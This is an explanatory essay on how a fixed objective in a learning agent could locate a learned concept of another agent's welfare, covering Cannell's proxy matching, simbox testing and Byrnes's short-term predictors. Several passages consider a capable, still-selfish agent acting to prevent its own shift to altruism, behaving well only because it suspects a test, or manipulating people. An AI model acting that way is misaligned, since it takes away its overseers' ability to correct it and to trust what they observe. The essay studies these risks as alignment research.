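# The circuit-grounding problem: how a fixed utility function could find a learned representation of what other agents want

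## The problem of connecting a fixed goal to a concept not yet learned

The circuit-grounding problem concerns animals and machines that learn. Genes or designers fix some of the agent's goals before it has learned anything. As it learns about the world, the agent may form a concept of what other agents want. If its goals are to include the good of those agents, something has to connect the goals to the concept. But nobody can tell in advance which neurons will carry the concept or when they will start to do so.

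The name "circuit-grounding problem" comes from Jacob Cannell's *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, a September 2022 essay about aligning artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the breadth of human ability. Cannell defines alignment as the degree to which one agent pushes the world in the direction that others would push it if they could. Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, has posed much the same problem about the human brain, where it bears on how genes could give rise to compassion, envy or the wish for admiration.

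### The parts of the agent

Two agents, A and B, share a world. A does better when it can predict what B will do next. When B gets what it wants, such as food, a toy or a turn in a game, it tends to smile, speak in a brighter voice and relax its posture. A starts out knowing none of this and has to learn it from what it sees and hears.

A's *fixed objective* is the part of A that scores outcomes or thoughts and is in place before learning starts. Many writers call it a utility function or a reward function. A's *world model* is the part of its network that learns to predict the world, including B. As A learns, some pattern of activity in the world model may come to rise when B is getting what it wants and fall when B is not. Such a pattern is a *welfare representation*, meaning activity that stands for how far another agent is getting what it wants. The *readout* is the connection that turns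 network activity into a number the fixed objective can use.

Cannell thinks the welfare representation is the easy part. An agent that grows up among others must cooperate and compete with them, so it has to predict their emotions, plans and reactions. He argues that a world model that does this well will contain sub-models of the others and their values. Value learning is therefore something "we get for free" in the right social environment. One would then align the agent by replacing its core utility function with a weighted average of the utilities its world model attributes to everyone else. He suggests giving more weight to agents who are well aligned, and perhaps to those whom the model captures accurately.

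He finds it hard to see how a utility function that existed from the start could connect to the relevant neurons. Learning could put them "anywhere in a sea of billions", and they form only after some unknown period of development.

Cannell predicts that an agent automatically learns what others value as it learns to predict them, and the rest of his argument depends on this. But A might predict B tolerably well using a loose set of rules about B's behaviour, none of which represents B's welfare. John Wentworth's pointers problem, the worry that what one agent values may match no variable in another's model, also casts doubt on the prediction. The wiring problem arises even if Cannell is right, and it is easiest to see if we assume he is.

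### Why no fixed address works

Let $x$ be what A sees and hears, and let $\theta_t$ be the strengths of all the connections in A's network after $t$ steps of learning. The network's activity is then

$$h_t = f(x; \theta_t),$$

a list of $n$ numbers, one for each neuron. The readout $g$ turns this list into a single number, and the objective is $U = g(h_t)$. *Finding Goals in the World Model*, a proposal for extracting a human operator's goals from a world model, has a similar layout: its utility functions take sequences of the model's internal states as their input.

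Let $v_B(x)$ measure how far B is actually getting what it wants. The designer would like $g(h_t)$ to be close to $v_B(x)$. For a well-trained network, some such $g$ may exist, and one could search for it after training. But the designer has to write $g$ down before $\theta_t$ exists, so the same $g$ has to work for whatever $\theta_t$ learning produces. Even if every trained network has a readout that works, there may be no single readout that works for all of them.

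The simplest candidate for $g$ is an address, such as "read neuron 7". To see why it fails, consider a network with a single hidden layer, a layer that lies between input and output. Its output is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j\,\sigma(w_j^{\top} x + b_j),$$

where unit $j$ has incoming connections $w_j$, a bias $b_j$ and outgoing connections $a_j$, and $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function. Now swap two units and let each take its connections along. The sum has the same terms in a different order, so the output is the same for every input, as *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) sets out.

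A layer of $n$ units has $n!$ such orderings, so 10 units give 3,628,800 layouts of the same function. The counts multiply across hidden layers if no two units in a layer have identical connections, according to *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles* (2019). Two hidden layers of 10 units therefore allow about 13 trillion layouts.

Training doesn't favor any of these layouts, because it responds to the network's predictions, which are identical in all of them. Suppose that A has three hidden units, that their activity is (0.9, 0.1, 0.4) when A sees B win a game, and that the first unit tracks B's welfare. Another training run could just as well have produced (0.1, 0.4, 0.9), with the third unit tracking B's welfare. Both versions of A predict B equally well, but a readout fixed on the first unit returns 0.9 in one and 0.1 in the other.

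The factorial somewhat overstates the difficulty of finding a single unit. If every unit draws its starting weights from the same random distribution, and the learning rule treats all units alike, the unit that comes to track B's welfare is equally likely to be in any of the $n$ positions. A fixed address therefore has a 1 in 10 chance of being right with ten units, and a 1 in a billion chance with a billion. The odds are worse if the concept is spread over several units. A readout that gives three particular units three different weights has 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 possible placements in a layer of ten, and only one is correct.

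Finding the right unit would still not settle how to interpret its activity. *Parameter Symmetries* also notes that, for a common class of activation functions, one can double a unit's incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weights without changing what the network computes. This doubles the unit's activity, so 0.9 in one network and 1.8 in another might represent the same degree of satisfaction in B.

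Specifying a direction, meaning a particular weighted mixture of neurons, does not help either. A transformer, the architecture behind large language models, passes information between layers along a shared list of numbers called the residual stream. *ARO* (2026) describes how to rotate this list, so that each entry becomes a mixture of the old entries, and adjust every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream to compensate. With a standard form of normalisation, the transformer computes exactly what it did before. There are infinitely many such rotations, and a direction that represents B's welfare before one of them will generally represent something else afterwards.

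These symmetries apply only to the inside of the network. *Weight-space symmetry* keeps the order of the inputs and outputs fixed, since the outside world gives those positions their meaning. A designer can know in advance which wires come from the camera and which drive the arm, and genes can likewise specify a nerve from the eye. The architecture may also narrow the search, because a representation that depends on B's face is probably somewhere downstream of vision, but it is less clear by how much. Cannell points out that in people who grow up without visual input, the brain modules that normally process vision can develop into a working echolocation system, so even the function of a whole region depends on experience.

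### Where, when and which

The reordering argument is only about location. Even if a tool could read every neuron in A at once, so that location no longer mattered, a connection made too early would still fail. In A's first days, the activity $h_t$ carries information about light and sound, and no readout can extract a concept that A has not formed. A connection formed at that stage will attach to whatever pattern happens to be there.

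Waiting creates another problem, because something else must drive A in the meantime. Cannell suggests empowerment, roughly the agent's ability to influence its own future, which must later give way to concern for others. He warns that switching too early may leave A with a poor model of other agents, while switching too late risks a powerful selfish agent. A also keeps learning after the connection forms, so $\theta_t$ keeps changing. In the extreme case, known as an ontological crisis, the agent's new picture of the world no longer contains the thing its goal referred to.

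Now suppose that A has finished learning and that someone can inspect all its neurons. Several patterns of activity correlate with how well B is doing. One tracks whether B is getting what it wants, another tracks B's smile, and a third may track how friendly B feels towards A. These patterns move together in ordinary play, but they diverge when B loses and smiles politely, or when B wins with its back turned. A readout attached to the smile pattern would give A a reason to produce smiles by any means, including ones B would hate. Prediction error can't be used to determine which pattern the designer meant, because a good world model needs all of them.

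The designer doesn't know where the representation will be, when it will form, or which of several similar candidates it will be. A method can solve one of these problems without solving the others. For instance, a perfect map of A's neurons would not by itself be enough to identify which pattern represents B's welfare.

### Why learning the readout is not enough

Instead of fixing $g$, the designer could fix a rule by which A learns $g$. Most of the proposed answers do this, but A then needs a teaching signal. In ordinary supervised learning, A would adjust $g$ to reduce the error $(g(h_t) - y)^2$, where $y$ is the teaching signal. Ideally $y$ would equal $v_B(x)$, B's actual welfare, but if A had a built-in source of that quantity, it would not need the learned representation.

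Steven Byrnes, in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (revised 2025), illustrates the dilemma with an example from the brain. An acquaintance called Rita makes a remark about politics which implies that she thinks he is stupid. He understands the remark through a firing pattern in his cortex, built from concepts of Rita, politics and conversation that he learned during his lifetime. That pattern is supposed to trigger an innate circuit for wanting others' admiration. The genome can't wire those neurons to the circuit directly, because it cannot specify which neurons they are. A learning algorithm might find the connection, but that explanation is incomplete unless it also says where the algorithm's "ground truth" signal comes from.

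Byrnes divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex and learns from scratch, and a Steering Subsystem, the hypothalamus and brainstem, whose logic is set by the genes. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), his most recent account, describes everything a person understands about the world as a "large unlabeled data structure" in the Learning Subsystem. The blog version gives a mock entry, "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823 with confidence 0.184", and nothing in it would show that it was about an insult.

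One response is to deny that the cortex learns from scratch. According to evolved modularity, a view Byrnes associates with Steven Pinker and Gary Marcus, evolution built specific capacities into the brain, including an intuitive grasp of social relations. If some innate module had dedicated neurons for other people's feelings, those neurons would have a known location and much of the problem would disappear. Byrnes's *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022) accepts something like this picture for the hypothalamus and brainstem but rejects it for the cortex. He expects innate detectors to be crude, partly because the human genome has only about 25,000 genes, which seems to him too few to build even a proper detector for trees. This argument is suggestive at best, because a gene count is a loose guide to what development can build. An artificial network that starts from random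 weights does learn from scratch, by construction.

### Harnad's symbol grounding problem

Both Cannell and Byrnes take the word "grounding" from an older debate. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how the symbols in a computer program could have meaning that doesn't depend on the people who interpret them. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each definition leads only to more characters, so the learner never reaches the things the characters refer to. Harnad proposed tying elementary symbols to the senses through feature detectors, some of them innate but most of them learned, since evolution could not foresee every category a person might need.

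In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask Harnad's question about neural networks, which compute with vectors (lists of numbers) rather than the symbols older programs used. They argue that some language models, particularly those fine-tuned on human feedback, have the causal and historical relations to the world that their internal states need in order to refer to things in it.

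Suppose they are right, and A's welfare representation truly refers to B's welfare. The circuit-grounding problem remains. Harnad's gap is between a symbol and the world, and A may have closed it through long experience of B's face and voice. The remaining gap is inside A, between the symbol and the objective that would need to use it, which was fixed before the symbol was learned and without any information about it. A can understand very well what B wants without that understanding affecting what A's objective rewards.

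### Five proposed answers

Cannell's answer is correlation-guided proxy matching, in which a crude built-in detector, such as one for smiles, helps to locate the learned pattern that tends to fire with it. Byrnes thinks this is on the right track and adds a signal from A's own feelings. The thought of B in pain partly overlaps with the thought of A in pain, so it involuntarily sends a faint version of that feeling to A's innate circuits. Alex Turner argues that the genome cannot directly access learned concepts. He expects values to form without the genome locating any concept, as simple rewards strengthen whichever concepts were active when the reward arrived. A fourth approach, available to engineers but not to evolution, is to train the network first, find the concept with interpretability tools, and connect it by hand. A fifth defines the target by a formula instead of locating it in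 the network, for example by rewarding A for increasing B's empowerment, the influence that B's actions have over B's own future.

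## Matching the concept to a simple built-in detector

Nobody can predict which of A's neurons will carry the welfare representation, but predicting when they will be active is fairly easy. They should fire more when B is laughing than when B is crying. Cannell's proposal, correlation-guided proxy matching, relies on this. The genome or the designer supplies a *proxy detector*, a simple circuit that responds roughly when the intended concept applies. The agent then connects its fixed objective to the learned neurons whose activity rises and falls with the detector's.

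Cannell thinks the circuit-grounding problem arose every time evolution added a learning system to an animal that already had instincts, and that proxy matching was probably the general solution. He divides the brain into an "oldbrain" of hardwired circuits and a "newbrain" that learns, which correspond roughly to Byrnes's Steering and Learning Subsystems. The newbrain extended the oldbrain without replacing it, which he says is why people still have a second, cruder set of sensory circuits even though they rely on the cortex to see and hear. The duplication fits his account, but the cruder visual circuits may also have persisted simply because they are fast enough to help animals dodge things.

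### How the matching works

Suppose the designer gives A a detector $p(x)$ that takes in raw sight and sound and returns a high number when it finds something like a smile. The designer can write $p$ before A has learned anything, because $p$ depends only on the raw inputs. At first $p$ can feed the fixed objective directly, so A responds to B's smiles, though only as well as such a crude detector allows.

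A's world model is learning in the meantime, and at some point it forms a rough representation of B's welfare. The matching happens around then, in a *critical period*, the limited stretch of development during which the readout is trained. Cannell describes the procedure in words, but a simple version is easy to write down. For each unit $j$ in the network, the learning rule computes

$$r_j = \operatorname{corr}\big(p(x),\, h_{t,j}\big),$$

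the correlation between the detector's output and that unit's activity over everything A experiences during the period. The objective then binds to the unit with the highest $r_j$. If the concept is spread over many units, the rule can look for a weighted mixture $w^{\top}h_t$ that follows $p$ closely.

In the last step the learned circuit takes over from the detector:

$$U = (1-\lambda)\,p(x) + \lambda\, g(h_t),$$

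where $g$ is the new readout and $\lambda$ rises gradually from 0 to 1.

Matching by correlation works despite the symmetries that defeat a fixed address. If another training run had put the welfare representation in the third unit instead of the first, the high correlation would have moved with it. Doubling a unit's activity leaves its correlation unchanged. If a rotation $R$ turns $h_t$ into $Rh_t$, the mixture $Rw$ gives the same readout as before, since $(Rw)^{\top}(Rh_t) = w^{\top}h_t$. The designer fixes the rule for finding the readout, and the mixture it finds differs from network to network.

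After the takeover, A's objective improves whenever its world model does. If A learns that B smiles politely after losing, its welfare representation will stay low when B does so. The smile detector can't learn this, so the matching has to stop at some point. If $p$ kept correcting $g$, every polite smile would push the readout back towards the detector's mistake.

The search for $g$ must also be restricted. A readout with billions of adjustable weights could learn to copy the detector exactly, including its errors, and the takeover would then achieve nothing. Binding to a pattern that the world model has already learned for other purposes, if one exists, avoids this because that learning doesn't favor the detector's particular errors.

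### Why a crude detector might be enough

Cannell argues that a detector can be simpler than the concept it finds, because it only has to pick the target out from the other things the network could be representing at one early stage of learning. In his example, a newly hatched chick has a circuit that detects something like large, persistent, nearby moving things, which in normal life are almost always its parents. The chick's newbrain then learns what the parents look like, which the circuit does not encode, and afterwards the chick follows only them.

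Picking one item out of a billion takes about 30 bits of information, since $2^{30}$ is a little over a billion. Describing a particular hen well enough to recognise her from any angle would take far more, but the detector only has to select a description learned from experience. A participant in the debate over Turner's argument suggested something similar for trees. The genome could in effect store a handful of compressed tree images, which could be used once the brain had developed to find the neuron that responded most strongly to them.

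The timing matters because A acquires more rival concepts as it learns. An adult can tell apart a friend who is happy, one who is happy for someone else's sake and one who is smiling to hide distress, and no smile detector could choose between these. A younger A may have only one rough notion of B being happy. If the objective binds to that notion, and the notion later becomes more accurate, the objective benefits. This is the best case for a crude detector, but it assumes that the early notion stays a single concept as it matures. If it splits into several finer concepts, the objective could end up bound to the wrong one.

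A more immediate difficulty is that a smile detector matches smiles better than it matches welfare, and A will surely learn a concept of smiles. Suppose the detector's output correlates at 0.5 with B's actual welfare, which A's welfare representation tracks perfectly, and at 0.9 with A's learned smile pattern. Matching would then pick the smile pattern.

Several detectors can do better than one. Suppose the designer adds circuits for a bright voice, a relaxed posture and laughter, each correlated at 0.5 with B's welfare and each making independent mistakes. The smile pattern is linked to the new detectors only through B's welfare, so its correlation with each of them is only about 0.28. Averaged over all four detectors, the smile pattern scores 0.43 and the welfare representation 0.5. With two detectors the smile pattern would still score higher than the welfare representation, and with three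 it would score slightly lower.

Cannell uses combinations of this sort to apply the idea to human emotions. For sexual attraction, he suggests that innate circuits first detect the general human form. More circuits then narrow the target using symmetry, body shape and other signals, while others suppress attraction to the people who were most familiar in childhood, usually kin. He treats jealousy as matching in two steps. A person first becomes attracted to someone and attends to them obsessively. Detectors for signs of interest, such as gaze, smiles, laughter and touch, can then help locate the learned concept that the object of their attraction is attracted to somebody else.

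He points out that these emotions go wrong in the ways one would expect. People are attracted to pictures, relatives who grow up apart can be attracted to each other, and people get angry at inanimate objects. People are rarely jealous of objects, which he attributes to the extra step in jealousy. These examples support the view that crude innate signals are involved, but they are weaker evidence for the matching itself, because other theories that start from crude signals, including Turner's, would predict many of the same mistakes.

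### Cannell's account of empathy

Empathy is the example closest to the problem of A and B. Cannell argues that evolution shaped both the way people show emotions and the way they detect them. People show emotions involuntarily through facial expressions, tone of voice, blinking and pupil size, and innate circuits detect these signs in others. The circuits can be simple because the signs evolved to be easy to read. He describes the result as a direct, non-verbal channel from one oldbrain to another. In his view, it evolved first among close kin, for example to help mothers understand what their infants needed, and then became more general.

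The detectors help the brain locate its learned representations of what other people are feeling. The brain then uses the same representations when it imagines and plans, which is a large part of what the learned circuit adds. A smile detector responds only to a smile in front of it, but an agent choosing between plans has to know how B would feel about something that hasn't happened yet.

But all these cues are displays, so the detectors' mistakes are not independent. Someone pretending to be pleased will smile, brighten their voice and relax their shoulders all at once. A learned pattern for "B is showing pleasure" would match every detector better than a pattern for B's pleasure would, and adding more detectors of the same kind wouldn't help.

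Cannell has a second proxy that could. While A simulates B's experience, A's own emotional circuits can respond to the simulation, which gives the matching another signal. If B loses a game and smiles, A's detectors register a smile, but imagining the loss gives A a pang. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), Cannell's follow-up to the essay that named the problem, explains why A would simulate B in this way. Most of the evidence a mind has about minds comes from itself, so it uses its model of itself as a template for others until it knows enough about a particular person to build a separate model. Chess players do this when they predict an opponent's move by asking what they would play in the opponent's position.

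Fear of death shows how the two parts might combine. Cannell thinks people learn about death rather than understanding it innately. They come to fear it when they learn that they are mortal, because death would end all their influence over the future. They can then work out that others fear it too by simulating others as themselves.

This proxy can fail because it assumes B is like A. For example, an A that hates losing will misread a parent who may be delighted to lose to their child. Psychologists call the habit of assuming others are like oneself social projection, and it leads people to overestimate how many others share their views. Still, matching needs signals that fail on different occasions, and this one will often fail on different occasions from a signal that fails when B is pretending. Byrnes gives the signal from one's own feelings a much larger role.

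Evolution needed an estimate of kinship to set how much we care about each person, and Cannell proposes that the brain uses the amount of cortical circuitry devoted to modelling that person, which grows with familiarity. Family members are usually the people we know best, and so, in his phrase, "to know someone is to love them". On its own, this would predict that people sympathise with rivals they have studied for years. He therefore proposes that the brain also compares how altruistic the other person seems with its own altruism or with some baseline, and adjusts its sympathy accordingly.

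### From self-interest to altruism

An artificial agent A built this way would go through four stages. In the first, A learns because it is driven by curiosity and its own empowerment, which are useful whatever it is later supposed to want.

The second stage develops from the first. Cannell argues that a drive for control applies equally to the position of a limb and a belief in someone else's head, since both are hidden variables that affect what the agent can do. A child discovers early that its parents' moods and opinions strongly affect its life, and tries to understand and influence them. In the same way, A would learn to model B and B's values while A was still entirely selfish.

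Proxy matching is the third stage. It finds these models inside A's network and gives the fixed objective a readout for each of the other agents. In the fourth, the objective shifts from A's own empowerment to what the others value. With $E_A$ for A's empowerment, $\hat u_i$ for the utility that A's world model attributes to agent $i$, and $w_i$ for the weight given to that agent, the shift can take the form

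$$U_t = (1-\alpha_t)\,E_A + \alpha_t \sum_i w_i\,\hat u_i,$$

with $\alpha_t$ moving from 0 to 1.

Cannell's warning about timing applies to the schedule for $\alpha_t$. An early shift would happen while the estimates $\hat u_i$ are still poor, and would also remove some of the drive that was teaching A about the world. If the shift comes late, a capable and still selfish A would have a reason to prevent it, because it could expect to have less power afterwards. There may be a time in between that avoids both problems, but the argument doesn't guarantee one, because the skill A needs to understand people well is also useful for manipulating them.

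Brains do seem to make this kind of change. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* describes sexual attraction, which develops at maturity, as the main way humans depart from seeking empowerment, along with love and altruism towards family and allies. But adolescents cannot rewrite their own development, and people remain partly selfish all their lives. A powerful artificial agent would need a more complete shift than evolution ever produced.

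It would also be hard to tell from A's behaviour whether the shift had worked. Money, knowledge and influence are useful for almost any goal, so an altruistic agent and a selfish one would begin by collecting the same things. Cannell acknowledges in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* that words and deeds alone won't distinguish the two, and he repeats the point in later remarks on the forum LessWrong, archived in *All of jacob_cannell's Comments + Replies*.

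### Why he would test the design in simulated worlds

The design leaves many choices open, including which detectors to use, when the critical period should start and how fast the objective should change. Cannell doesn't expect theory to settle them. He wants developers to raise many agents in simulated worlds with no connection to the outside, which he calls simboxes, see which agents turn out to be altruistic, and improve the design from there. The agents would lack even the concepts of computation and simulation, so they couldn't suspect they were being tested and behave well for that reason. If a late handover produced a tyrant, it would do no harm outside the simulation.

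Byrnes strongly supports building simboxes but thinks this ignorance has a drawback. The more an agent's world differs from the real one, the less we can learn from its behaviour about a similar agent trained in reality, and learning about computers could change an agent's outlook in ways that are hard to predict. Cannell replies that human altruism seems to work about as well in people born in 2000 as in people born in the year 0, despite their very different ideas about the world, and that an alignment method for AI should be at least as robust. The comparison is reasonable but limited, because neither group learned that its whole world had been an experiment.

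Keeping agents ignorant may also be impractical. In Cannell's collected comments, another forum member argued that it is probably very hard to train a system that can replace top human experts without it understanding that it is an AI. Weaker systems could more easily remain unaware, but experiments on them might be less informative about the more capable ones. The objection is strongest for models trained on human text, which is full of discussion of AI. It is weaker for Cannell's agents, which would learn from life in their own world.

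### Where the detector would come from

In a simulation, the designer may be able to read whether B is getting what it wants from a variable in the program that runs B. Byrnes pointed out to Cannell that developers who were happy with their simbox results would still have to train an agent in the real world, where they would need a detector that works on real people. He asked whether anyone could write the code for that detector today, then walk around town and see what it produced. If not, he asked what research would make it possible.

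The first of Cannell's two answers was to reverse-engineer the brain's empathy system, meaning the innate displays and the circuits that detect them, and build the same detectors into the AI. He thought neuroscientists might already be doing some of this work, for instance by scanning people while they read or imagine emotional scenes, and he cited two reviews of brain imaging research on emotion. According to one of them, many studies have failed to locate the basic emotions in the brain. Even a successful study would mostly show what an adult brain does after decades of learning. The detector has to work before that learning, so evidence from newborns and the brainstem would be more relevant.

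Byrnes agrees with the aim but doubts that the existing literature is enough to achieve it. He guesses that Cannell expects human social instincts to consist of around five separate innate reactions. Byrnes himself expects about thirty, and he thinks working them out will be a big research project with non-obvious results. Cannell doesn't claim that the literature already contains the answer. He expects neuroscience to help about as much as it has helped deep learning, and he thinks much of the remaining research is to reverse-engineer these instincts, then test and improve them in simulations.

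Cannell's second answer was to take the detector from another AI. Developers would train one agent, use interpretability tools to find its models of other agents and their values, and extract those circuits. They would then install them as proxy detectors in the next agent. The arrangement of neurons in the new agent doesn't matter, provided the developers copy everything the circuit needs, starting from the camera and the microphone. If $\theta^{(1)}$ stands for the first agent's finished connections and $g^{(1)}$ for the readout that the developers found, the new detector is

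$$p(x) = g^{(1)}\big(f(x;\theta^{(1)})\big).$$

Like the smile detector, this depends only on the input $x$, and the second agent can match its own concepts to it in the usual way.

Such a detector could be far better than anything an engineer could write by hand, and the first agent would not have to be aligned, or even very capable, as long as it understood people. Developers could instead use the tools that find the concept in the first agent directly on the second, but an advantage of copying is that the detector is in place from the second agent's first day. The matching can then happen while that agent is still weak and its developers are not yet under pressure to inspect a powerful mind quickly.

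Copying has its own risks. If the developers mistook a smile pattern for a welfare representation, the second agent would start with an excellent smile detector and be more likely to bind to smiles. A circuit from an agent that grew up in a simbox might also fail on real faces, which is the question Byrnes originally raised. He thinks the plan is a good idea but wants some positive reason to believe it will work. He summed up their disagreement as Cannell saying maybe it will work and himself saying maybe it won't.

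### How reliable the matching is

Turner doubts that this kind of matching happens even in the brain. In *human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), he says he thinks the genome would struggle to find the concept of death in a human brain, for much the same reasons that an engineer would struggle to find the concept of a tree in a trained neural network. He concludes that the genome can't make people afraid of death by wiring up a circuit that detects when they are thinking about death.

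Cannell's explanation of that fear doesn't need such a circuit. He traces the fear to learning that one is mortal, so innate circuits only have to cover dangers that could kill a child before then. The cues for these dangers, such as very loud sounds, fast-moving large objects and steep drops, are simple enough to detect. For emotions that do have to be connected to a learned concept, he proposed that the genome uses proxy matching.

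Turner replied that the comment was good overall but didn't seem to show that the genome had solved the problem of reliably locating learned concepts. Cannell took the disagreement to be about the word "reliably". He said the matching is only reasonably reliable, and only when the early environment is sufficiently normal. A chick that hatches beside a person or a glider may follow that instead of its mother.

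This concession weakens the theory of the brain very little, because evolution can tolerate a method that fails in some individuals, and most chicks do hatch next to a hen. Engineers have less room for error if a single badly matched agent could be dangerous. But they can control the early environment in a way that evolution never did. They can fill it with honest displays and include cases where smiles and welfare don't match. After the critical period, an unusual environment can no longer cause the detector to select the wrong concept, although it can still expose a wrong choice made earlier.

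Because such errors are likely, Byrnes would judge the procedure by whether people would be happy with what the agent ends up wanting, and spend less time asking whether the intended target was ideal. Any choice of detector, settings and environment will produce an agent that wants something, but he thinks it is unrealistic to expect that to be exactly what the designer intended.

Cannell doesn't appear to have changed the matching procedure since 2022, but he did change the target soon after the first essay. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* argues that a safe AI can aim to empower people without a detailed model of human values, although Cannell told Byrnes that short-term wishes would still need a learned model. Byrnes asked whether the new target would still require proxy matching. Cannell said it would, and suggested that the agent's model of its own empowerment could serve as the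 proxy for everyone else's.

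## Reading another's feelings through one's own

Cannell treats A's own emotional responses as a second proxy, useful when B's face is misleading. Byrnes bases his account of the brain almost entirely on these responses. In his view, the genes supply a detector for the presence of another person and link it to circuits that already register A's own happiness and pain, so they don't need to supply a detector for happiness or pain in other people.

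That is much easier for an innate circuit, because A's world model infers how B feels. The difficulty is getting that inference to a circuit that can act on it.

### How a predictor connects learning to instinct

Byrnes's Learning Subsystem includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. His Steering Subsystem, in the hypothalamus and brainstem, has innate circuits that make pain bad, and food good when one is hungry, so they play the same role as A's fixed objective. Byrnes thinks social instincts also originate in the Steering Subsystem. He cites rodent studies in which groups of neurons in the hypothalamus control social behaviour, and the fact that children crave admiration from a very young age even when it brings them no practical benefit.

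A *short-term predictor* links the two subsystems. It is a small supervised learner with three parts. The context is the learned activity that it takes as input, the output is a single signal that it sends to the Steering Subsystem, and the supervisor is the correct answer, which the Steering Subsystem sends back. If $c$ is the context, $s$ the supervisor and $\hat s$ the output, a simple version is

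$$\hat s = w^{\top}c, \qquad w \leftarrow w + \eta\,(s-\hat s)\,c,$$

where $w$ holds the strengths of the connections and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets how much the predictor changes after an error.

Byrnes calls these predictors Thought Assessors in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, and uses a gosling to show how one might work. The gosling's "MOMMY" predictor takes visual activity as its context. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a crude innate image processor looks for anything roughly like a mother goose. When it finds a candidate, it sends the predictor a high supervisor signal, and the predictor adjusts its connections so that whatever the gosling is seeing produces a high output. After the 16th hour, the error signal stays at zero, so the predictor stops learning. From then on, innate circuits can reward the gosling for staying close to whatever makes "MOMMY"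 fire.

Byrnes's example of the gosling, like Cannell's of the chick, is a case of matching by correlation, with the image processor as the proxy detector. Byrnes adds that the genes lay down the predictor's output wire in advance and that learning determines what activates it. He offers the example as practice in this way of thinking and says he hasn't read enough about imprinting to know whether the story is correct.

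### Why another's pain sends a faint signal

The gosling's predictor works because something innate can supply a rough answer to train on. A has no such signal for B's feelings, but it has an excellent one for its own. Byrnes proposes training the readout on A's feelings and then using it while A is thinking about B.

Suppose A has a predictor for cringing, and its context contains three learned patterns: one for a punch in the stomach, one for "me" and one for B. When someone punches A, the punch and "me" patterns are both active, and A cringes. If both patterns' connections to the predictor start at zero, the learning rule strengthens them equally until each is 0.5 and the output is 1. When A later watches someone punch B, the punch pattern is active but the "me" pattern is not, so the predictor outputs 0.5 and A's innate circuits receive a weak cringe signal.

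Byrnes calls this a *transient empathetic simulation*. The signal arrives through a pathway genetically dedicated to cringing, so innate circuits can respond to it without further decoding.

A transient simulation is involuntary, lasts a fraction of a second and need not lead to kindness, whereas empathy in the usual sense is often deliberate and takes a second or more. Byrnes suspects that ordinary empathy occurs when the signal is strong and long-lasting enough for A's own feelings to change to match it. If B is suffering, A then suffers too, and has a reason either to help or to stop paying attention.

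His evidence for the transient kind is mostly indirect. He notices that he feels proudest at the exact moment he imagines a friend being impressed. He also argues that such signals would arise automatically in the kind of brain he describes, and says he can't think of another way to build most social instincts. This last argument is weak, since Cannell and Turner have both proposed other ways.

Another serious flaw of the simple predictor is that it will learn to ignore B. Each time A watches someone punch B and doesn't cringe, the supervisor's signal is 0, so the predictor's output of 0.5 counts as an error. If A keeps learning from both kinds of punch, the connections settle at 1/3 for the punch, 2/3 for "me" and −1/3 for B. The output for a punch to A is still 1, but the output for a punch to B has fallen from 0.5 to 0.

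Researchers disagree about whether empathy needs special machinery. *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023) argues that it arises by default from the way mammalian brains work, without evolution having to select for it. Byrnes replied in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) that one's own happiness and someone else's are not very similar situations, and that brains easily learn different feelings for situations that partly overlap. The punch example supports him, because a predictor that never stops learning will tell A and B apart as soon as its context allows. Something therefore has to switch the learning off at the right moments.

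### The four ingredients

*Neuroscience of human social instincts* explains how the brain might do this with four ingredients. The first is innate detection of one's own species. Nearly all animals treat their own kind differently from other animals when they mate, fight or care for young, so Byrnes is confident that they have innate circuits for recognising their own species by sight, sound, touch or smell. He proposes that these circuits trigger a *social attention reflex*, a fast, involuntary reaction like a startle.

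Short-term predictors then let thoughts trigger the reflex too. People get nervous when someone tells them there is a spider behind them, although their innate spider detector has detected nothing, because a predictor has learned to connect the idea of a spider with the reaction. In the same way, A's social attention reflex can fire when A just thinks of B.

Controlling attention and learning rate protects the signal. A's concepts of feelings have to agree with what its body is doing only while A pays attention to its body. At other times they can represent something else, just as a person looking at a swamp can picture a dress. Byrnes proposes a predictor that takes these concepts as its context and learns only while A is attending to its own body. He calls it an "interoceptive concept finder" (interoception is the sense of one's own bodily state) and likens it to the linear probes that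 AI researchers train to find concepts in a network.

The learning has to stop at other times, such as when A reads a novel. If the hero is in a rage, A's concept of rage is active even though A is calm. A predictor that learned from this would start to give the concept less weight in predicting real anger. Setting the learning rate to zero prevents this change, while the predictor still produces an output.

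Finally, when the social attention reflex fires, A briefly pays less attention to its own bodily signals. Its active concepts of feelings then become those that best fit the rest of its thoughts, which are now about B. A has learned from its own experience that smiling goes with pleasure, so seeing B smile weakly activates the concept of pleasure, and the predictor responds. A gate lets the predictor's output through only while the reflex is active, so the circuits beyond the gate can treat it as information about someone else.

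An earlier version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* shows how A could keep B's feelings apart from its own feelings about B. Suppose B is A's tyrannical boss. One predictor of stress takes what A sees as context and learns that B's arrival is stressful for A. The concept finder takes only A's concepts of feelings as context, so it doesn't learn this pattern, but it does respond when B seems stressed.

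Like Cannell's second proxy, this arrangement can register B's disappointment behind a polite smile. A's readout was also never trained with B's smile as the label, so there is no reason to expect it to be wrong whenever the smile is misleading.

Byrnes doubts that innate responses to particular facial expressions are the main explanation for social instincts, partly because blind people seem to have normal social intuitions. This counts against a version of Cannell's theory that relies only on faces, but Cannell also includes tone of voice, which blind people can hear.

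One reader of the post objected that the thought "she's happy" may resemble the thought "I'm happy" without resembling the experience of happiness. Byrnes replied that the brain can learn an association in one direction and use it in the other. A learns from its own life which outward signs accompany a feeling, and seeing those signs in B can later bring the feeling to mind. This explains how the right concept could become active, but it doesn't establish whether the resulting signal is strong enough to shape what A wants.

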